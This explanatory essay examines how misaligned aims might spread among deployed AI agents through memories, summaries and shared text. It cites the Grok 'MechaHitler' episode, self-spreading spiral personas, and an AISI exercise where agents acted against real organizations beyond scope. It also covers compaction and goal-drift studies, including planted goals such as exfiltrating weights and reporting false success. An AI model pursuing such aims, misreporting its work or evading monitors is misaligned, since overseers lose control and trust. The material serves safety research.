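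Developers can take some precautions without predicting what will evolve. The model was mostly aligned when the developer released it, so a fresh copy without the memories can inspect the store or monitor the working agent. It might miss a problem because it lacks context, but the memories can't have influenced it. Developers can also delete memories from time to time, or split one shared store into several independent ones so that an aim that spreads in one doesn't reach the others.

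Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and said there were no clear concrete examples. It was also uncertain whether misaligned values would spread through stored text, shared files or continued training.

### Is selection among memories strong enough?

The main reply in the discussion of Mallen's post compares memory with reinforcement learning, which puts a model through a great many rounds of strong selection and can change its weights. Selection among text memories is weaker and leaves the weights, and therefore most of the model's character, unchanged. According to the reply, if training hasn't produced a model that seeks power, this milder process is unlikely to do so. It would more likely spread the faults that training already encourages, such as careless work or tricks that make a result look successful.

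Short-term habits also spread faster. Suppose that notes recording a habit of marking failing checks as passed grow 5 percent a day relative to neutral notes, while notes about a long-term aim double relative to neutral notes only when a six-month project succeeds. After 180 days, the notes about the habit would be about 6,500 times as common relative to neutral notes as they were at the start, and those about the long-term aim only twice as common. In a store with limited space, the habit would crowd out the long-term aim well before the first project succeeded. These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off: selecting memories by their long-term results leaves time for few rounds of selection.

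Mallen answered that deployment makes long-term aims more natural. During training, almost nothing an AI does affects the world after the episode ends, except through changes to its own weights. In deployment, it returns to the same project, and what it leaves for later sessions can determine whether the project succeeds. An agent assigned an ambitious task might start to protect its current goals simply because it wants the task to go well. The critic agreed that thinking about long-term consequences is more natural in deployment, but still expected text memories to be fairly harmless, because it is hard to find any text that makes current models scheme consistently.

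That last point fits the theory of iterated learning. The fixed weights act somewhat like a prior, and a stray aim has to survive being read and rewritten by a model that doesn't share it, so its advantage in copying would have to exceed the pull of those rewrites. The reply would be weaker if a developer worked hard against scheming in training but hardly at all in deployment. It would also be weaker if future memories consisted of learned numbers or changes to the weights, because the model's character would then no longer stay fixed.

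Storing memories as text makes them easier to inspect, but an agent could also copy them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a scenario in which an agent uses copies of the files that define its personality to start new agents, without having to steal the model's weights.

### Grok and "MechaHitler"

Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, describes a real example in Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. After Grok's release, odd character traits spread until it often called itself "MechaHitler". The post suggests they spread through the internet. Grok's answers are public, so it could pick up in a later conversation what it had written in an earlier one.

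This is weak evidence for evolution among memories. Grok could have used the same name in many conversations at once without copying it from earlier posts, either because its instructions or software had changed or because users found it funny to prompt for the name. To separate these explanations, someone would have to check whether Grok used the name mainly when earlier posts containing it were in its context.

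Even if copying explained the episode, it would support only Mallen's claim that a trait can spread between conversations after release. Mallen's more worrying claim is that aims spread because they motivate an AI to spread them, and nothing in the episode suggests that Grok adopted the name to influence its later conversations.

The follow-up post describes this kind of spread as the most plausible near-term route to a consistently misaligned AI. It still calls this route quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were poor at long-term planning and at hiding what they did. According to the post, Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed the possibility, but comparable documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI did not.

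### Spiral personas

A second example fits the argument better. In 2025, Adele Lopez searched through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She found people reporting that a persona had "awakened" in their chatbot, often one preoccupied with spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Many of these personas then persuaded their users to help spread them.

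They spread mainly through two kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" are files that describe one persona so that it can return later or move to another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Some users also posted long manifestos, partly in the hope that companies would train future models on them.

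Spiral personas arguably meet all of Lewontin's conditions. They differ from one another, people copy the texts that define them, and some of those texts work better than others. Many also valued their own continuation, the kind of motive Mallen's argument requires. However, searching Reddit for personas that spread mostly turns up ones that want to spread, so we can't tell from personas found this way how much the motive helps.

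The timing suggests that the model itself, rather than selection among texts, may explain why the personas were similar. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, and the vast majority came from GPT-4o. An update to that model on March 27 fits the rise better than ChatGPT's new memory for past chats, which arrived on April 10, although users often credited the memory feature. If one version of GPT-4o had an attractor, meaning that it tended to produce spiral personas by itself, thousands of people could have met similar personas without any of them descending from another. Lopez also wasn't sure whether the personas shared an ideology or had merely arrived at similar themes.

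People did most of the copying, too, by pasting prompts and posting files. An agent with its own memory store wouldn't need a willing person to do the copying, which could make spread easier. But it would also lose the users who selected the most striking personas and tested which seeds worked.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later post, treats the underlying pattern of text as what spreads and the persona as its symptom. A friendly, sincere persona could therefore be a symptom of a pattern that spreads aggressively. Similarly, an honest-sounding note about helping the library could still carry an aim that displaces the librarian's instructions.

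The post also predicts that, if selection is strong, different strains will develop for different routes, such as one suited to long private relationships and another to public posts. Features that help a persona spread, such as a wish to continue existing, should last, while decorative ones like spirals should drift. If behavior, style and the kinds of users still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, by the post's account.

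A proper test would compare recent accounts with the ones Lopez collected and allow for changes in the models. Companies replace their chatbots every few months, so spirals could disappear from Reddit just because a new model has a different attractor. The most informative comparison would use accounts from people who still run the same old model, because any new strain among them must have come from the texts or the users.

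## Do lossy memories wash out stray aims or concentrate them?

Nearly every memory step loses some information. Repeated losses may gradually remove a stray aim (the wash-out hypothesis), or they may remove other things faster, so that the aim makes up a growing share of what the agent has left (the concentration hypothesis).

Lossy memories might wash out stray aims because the program puts the system prompt and instruction file back into the context window every session, which restores the assigned aim however badly the last summary damaged it. A stray aim is renewed only by the agent's own notes, which any compaction or clean-up could lose. The model that rewrites those notes also still has its original weights, so its rewriting should pull them toward the character it had at release. If this is right, an agent that has worked for a year should behave much like a fresh copy with the same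 instructions.

Lossy memory may concentrate stray aims because memory steps mostly keep whatever seems useful for continuing the work, regardless of who wanted it. When an agent acts on a stray aim, it produces results, open tasks and recent notes, all of which a compactor tends to keep. Summaries also drop the hedges and restrictions that would have limited the aim. If this is right, a year-old agent should differ from a fresh copy, and the difference should grow with the number of compactions.

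### Three aims and five compactions

The retention rates in this table are invented.

| Kind of aim | Kept at each compaction | Still present after five |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | 20% | 0.03% |
| Linked to the task | 95% | 77% |
| Prompts one extra copy whenever it survives | 60% of copies | 40% |

The first two results are 0.2⁵ and 0.95⁵. For the aim that prompts copies, each copy either disappears, with probability 0.4, or becomes two, with probability 0.6. The average number of copies therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per round.

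The aim still usually dies out. Let *q* be the chance that an aim starting from one copy eventually disappears. Either the agent loses that copy in the first round, or the copy becomes two and both lines later disappear:

*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. When the average number of copies is growing, the smaller solution is correct, so the aim eventually dies out in two-thirds of cases. The average still grows because the surviving cases produce so many copies. After five rounds, the aim is still present in about 40 percent of cases, with about six copies in each.

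An aim's chance of survival depends heavily on how many copies it starts with. The catalogue agent had six entries on the nightly report. If each behaved this way independently, the chance that all six lines would die out is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent. Merging duplicates would make survival unlikely, because an aim that always goes back to one copy has only an 8 percent chance of surviving five rounds at 60 percent retention. An aim with a retention rate of 20 percent would die out even if it doubled every time it survived, because its average number of copies would be multiplied by 0.4 each round.

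Both hypotheses can hold for the same agent. Suppose it has picked up 100 stray aims, of which 90 are unrelated to its work and ten help with it. At the invented rates, about eight would remain after five compactions, nearly all of them from the ten that help. The agent would have far fewer stray aims, but the remaining ones would be the hardest to distinguish from assigned work.

Some measured survival rates are close to the invented ones. The rate was about 94 percent for feature requirements in real Claude Code sessions and 20.5 percent for unsupported decisions and to-dos in Min and Chen's summaries. But about six times as many of those unsupported entries lasted through three summaries as would have if the rate had stayed at 20.5 percent. Some entries are evidently more durable than others, so one that has survived once is more likely to survive again. Repeatedly multiplying by the average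 rate therefore underestimates how long the most durable aims last.

### Unrelated aims need a lossy step to fade

Adding other notes around an unrelated aim is not enough to wash it out, even though this should be the easiest kind of aim to remove. Das and colleagues had a deliberately misaligned agent write a goal into memory, then ran up to 100 unrelated sessions with the same memory. After every ten sessions, they used eight runs to check whether a new agent with an ordinary prompt would carry out the goal.

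Eight of the ten combinations of model and goal involved work that added many notes. In five of those, the new agent still carried out the goal nearly every time after 100 sessions. In two of them, the memory had grown by about 58 kilobytes of unrelated text.

The sessions could add entries but not delete them, and the program loaded the memory into every session. The goal therefore never had to pass through a summary, a retrieval step or an expiry rule. This is good evidence that an agent can find and follow an old instruction among many other notes, but it doesn't show how many compactions the instruction would have survived.

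The three goals that faded were the most harmful in this part of the study. One was to copy the model's weights to a computer outside the operator's network. Gemini 3.1 Pro came across it in the eleventh session and added a warning that the instruction was malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 compared another goal with its surroundings in the first session and flagged it as inconsistent or planted. GPT-5 Mini never explicitly rejected the third goal, but followed it less often as other notes accumulated.

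So a well-behaved model can neutralize an aim by judging it, even if the memory system deletes nothing. This protection may be weaker for mild aims. Two that lasted were softening the wording of emails a user had dictated and reporting a success while leaving out the rest of the results. These look more like ordinary working habits than sabotage. Das and colleagues tested each goal with only one model here, so differences between the models could also explain the result. In their larger set of two-session tests, though, when the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, agents carried out clearly harmful goals in 48 percent of runs and goals that were merely undesirable in context in 68 percent.

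### Aims that help the task

Compaction prompts favor anything connected to the current work. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt used by OpenAI's Codex. Under that prompt, a summary should include progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and "clear next steps". The catalogue agent's target for the nightly report could count as a decision, and as a next step whenever a new report arrived. A compactor might even list it as a constraint by mistake. The plan to argue for keeping the agent fits none of these categories on a day spent merging duplicates.

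When the state of a task is simple and plainly written, compactors can preserve even its unfinished parts. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), twelve models each compacted the same research session, which contained a list of prizewinners and an unresolved clue about a paper. Every version kept the list and marked the clue as open. Agents that continued from these versions finished in two to five actions, compared with eleven for the original agent.

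However, compaction can also lose an aim that is linked to the task. *Wait...what was I doing?* examines a session in which a user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without unwanted line breaks and spaces. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to do this and settled on that plan in its private reasoning. Compaction happened before it had written any code for the plan. The agent then took another approach and wrongly told the user that the original one was impossible.

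The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only the compaction method:

| Compaction method | Runs that continued the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 |
| TC, which keeps all user messages and the agent's visible text word for word | 24 of 35 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which keeps mainly the most recent material | 12 of 35 |

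TC is the researchers' own method. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer hosted model, and an ordinary summary, the agent did not continue the plan in any of 20 runs. All of the summaries left out the plan and falsely described the investigation as finished, with no solution found.

This supports wash-out, because the lost plan was the agent's own idea and directly useful for the assigned task. A stray aim formed only in an agent's reasoning could disappear just as easily, since the program's ordinary summarizer isn't given the reasoning. The rates may be unusually low, though, because the researchers chose a session in which compaction had already caused a problem.

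In the experiment, a plan could also persist without being written down. A version of TC that couldn't recover the agent's earlier reasoning still continued the plan in 40 of 70 runs, apparently because the agent could infer its intentions from its visible remarks and actions. The same should apply to stray aims. If so, a compaction method that better preserves an agent's direction will also better preserve its stray aims.

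### Assigned aims that lose their limits

An assigned aim can also become dangerous if it survives compaction but the restriction on it does not. At the loss rates from real Claude Code sessions, and assuming the two survive independently, an agent would keep a feature requirement but lose an exclusion about 65 percent of the time after five compactions, and would keep both only about 7 percent of the time. Losing the restriction is then both wash-out and concentration, because it leaves the aim less restricted.

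Some people cite a July 2026 incident as a real case of an aim surviving compaction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Researchers who study how misalignment spreads have since described one agent's misaligned goals as persisting through several compactions, and the summaries may have passed on incorrect assumptions.

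AISI's public account, *Incident Report* (2026), supports only part of this description. It attributes the agents' behavior to completing their assigned task and doesn't mention compaction. The aim was therefore assigned, and a summary that preserved it was working as intended. Nobody had told the agents to avoid this kind of action, so summarization hadn't removed a limit on the aim.

The evidence for the mistaken assumptions is stronger. According to AISI, errors in the task prompt led the agent in a number of runs to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. However, some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agent in the most serious case appeared to believe, wrongly, that an outside software project was connected to its task.

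The timeline in that diagram covers 34.5 hours, so the agent's history probably went through several compactions. But an uncompacted history would also have contained the mistake. To show that compaction made the mistake worse, someone would have to compare the summaries with the original text and find, for example, that "may be connected" had become "is connected".

### Aims that prompt their own rewriting

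An aim can also last because pursuing it gives the agent more to write about. One example comes from AI Village, a public project in which AI agents work toward goals on their own computers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that an adversary was sabotaging its computer and published a manifesto with what it considered proof. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), this had gone on for weeks by June 2026.

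The agent adopted the aim of fighting an adversary, which nobody had assigned, and this aim displaced the goals that the project's organizers had set. The agent's actual problem was mostly that it clicked in the wrong places. It presumably took every failed click as new evidence of sabotage, which it could record and reread later.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory also tended to exaggerate events. The project's director had earlier explained that the agents' problems were mainly user error. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* reports that Gemini recorded this as "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation". It accepted the correction but described it as dramatically as it had the original mistake.

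In June, the organizers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how those agents talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its belief in nine minutes. The correction was still in its memory a week later. Gemini went back to working on assigned goals, though it now blamed software bugs instead of an adversary.

The memory store therefore kept the stray aim for weeks and then kept its correction just as well. Plausibly, the particular story was in the memory, while a tendency to blame the surroundings was in the weights and produced a new story when the old one was gone. This is a single case, though, and it was told mainly for entertainment.

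### Does a long history change the goal?

Goal drift can also begin before any compaction, because of what has accumulated in the context window. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models from 2024, each managing a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pressed it to pursue profit instead.

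For purchases, the drift score compares the share of the budget that goes to the right stocks in an ordinary run (*φ*₀) and in a run with pressure (*φ*₁):

drift = *φ*₀ − *φ*₁

If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero.

Another version of the test is closer to the problem of stray aims. The agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps as a means of reducing emissions later, then recognize when to switch back. An agent that kept pursuing profit would have turned a temporary means into a lasting goal, as the catalogue agent might with its error target. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and always bought the right stocks after the switch, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell most of the old ones.

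To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they emptied the context window before the switch, leaving only the system prompt and the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of the phase. The agent seems to have kept pursuing the old goal because it could still see its own past actions, which it tended to imitate.

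This is fairly direct evidence for wash-out, because removing the record removed most of the old goal's influence. But emptying the window is far more drastic than compaction, and the system prompt restated the real goal. A summary that described buying profitable stocks as the current strategy could have had the opposite effect.

Newer models resist pressure better, but they can still pick up drift from another agent's history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the stock simulation with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time assigning profit as the goal. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from the older GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted over its own 30 steps.

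After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the correct goal. In a harder test in which the goal changed, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited from earlier steps. All the runs in the first takeover test continued the same GPT-4o-mini history, so the results could depend on peculiarities of that history.

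A model's own history can have the same effect. When the researchers changed the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. A simple test of whether a model obeys the system prompt over a conflicting user message didn't reliably predict which models would resist drift.

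These experiments suggest that a record of actions can carry an aim that isn't written anywhere in memory. Compaction could help by removing examples that a model would otherwise imitate. But Menon and colleagues passed on complete histories, so their results don't show whether a summary of GPT-4o-mini's work would have increased or reduced the drift passed on.

### Will a model continue someone else's misconduct?

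Another kind of test starts with misaligned behavior already in progress. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses prefilling, which means placing text in a model's context as though the model had written it. The text comes from 500 transcripts of misaligned actions, and the researchers check whether the model continues the misconduct or admits to it.

The test is meant to be hard for a misaligned model to pass consistently, because the model would have to distinguish its real misconduct from a planted record, confess to the planted misconduct every time, and never accidentally confess to the real misconduct. For a well-aligned model, the test measures whether it can recover from a lapse. Researchers working on similar tests report preliminary evidence that leading models sometimes continue the misconduct they find.

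Models can sometimes tell that someone else wrote the text, which weakens this method. A model that recognizes a planted history may treat it as a test or another agent's mistake, and then behave differently than it would after a real lapse of its own. Some models that continue the planted behavior may also be following the role that the history established.

Stored notes can also carry a goal from one model to another. In experiments by Das and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one harmful goal in one of eight runs when it had to write the note itself, but in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini wrote it. In most combinations where changing the note's author raised the rate, the model reading the note followed a planted one almost every time. When it worked alone, it had usually failed because it didn't write the goal down. A model's tendency not to write such notes is therefore little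 protection if it shares a memory store with a less careful model.

### How to count the compactions

The most direct experiment would plant a stray aim and count how many compactions it survives. Researchers working on the spread of misalignment were still listing this as future work after the July 2026 incident. Das and colleagues ran the closest experiment, but they never compacted the memory.

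A good version would plant harmless aims of all four kinds in otherwise identical histories. For the catalogue agent, these might be mentioning a certain bird in every report, keeping error counts low, merging records without the rare-books restriction, and writing a reminder about an unusual date format in every set of notes. After each compaction, the researchers would record whether the summary still included the aim and whether the agent still acted on it. These could easily differ, since an agent can infer a missing aim from its past actions or ignore one it has just read.

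Waiting for survivors would be inefficient for aims that fade quickly. At the hypothetical retention rate of 20 percent, 1,000 histories would most likely contain no survivors after five compactions. It would be better for the researchers to estimate retention one compaction at a time. With 200 histories, they could measure a 20 percent rate to within about 6 percentage points. They could then copy the histories in which the aim survived and compact those again to see whether an aim that has survived once is more likely to survive again.

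The experiment would also need runs without a planted aim. Suppose the model invents the error target in 10 percent of rounds when it is absent, and keeps it in 20 percent of rounds when it is present. In the long run, the target would be present about 11 percent of the time, even though compaction usually removes it. Without the comparison runs, researchers could mistake an aim that the weights keep producing for one that survived in memory.

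### Should risk reports cover changes after release?

AI companies publish risk reports that rely heavily on pre-release tests. In 2026, some safety researchers argued that these reports should also cover misalignment that develops or spreads while a model is in use. A harmful aim might arise only later, in some rare situation such as an unusually ambitious real-world project, so a model could become misaligned without having deceived its testers.

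Anthropic covered such spread in its risk report for Claude Mythos. Its main reassurance was that Mythos was too poor at stealthy long-term planning to avoid being noticed fairly quickly. The critics largely accepted this, but objected that the report's overall assessment didn't use the analysis and that the reassurance would no longer hold as models became better planners.

The critics also answered two other defenses a company might offer. The first is that earlier models had been in use without any such spread. They replied that past experience is a weaker guide to more capable models, and that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode already looked like a mild example. The second is that early attempts would happen at random moments and mostly fail, which would warn the company. But a model with a long-term goal has a reason to wait for a good opportunity, so its first attempt might be one that could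 succeed.

Companies have some reason for optimism, because an aim that spreads through text has to pass through summaries, memory files, repositories or messages, and they can monitor all of these. But complete monitoring would be expensive and could conflict with users' privacy. The experiments on goal drift also suggest that a monitor that looks for stated goals could miss an aim that exists only as a pattern in a record of ordinary-looking actions.

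The critics proposed that Anthropic add a separate section on misalignment spreading between copies of a model. They also wanted its overall assessment to consider whether a model's motivations change during use, instead of assuming they stay as they were at release. A simple first step would be to give the same tasks to agents with months of accumulated memory and to fresh copies of the same model, and publish how much their behavior differs.
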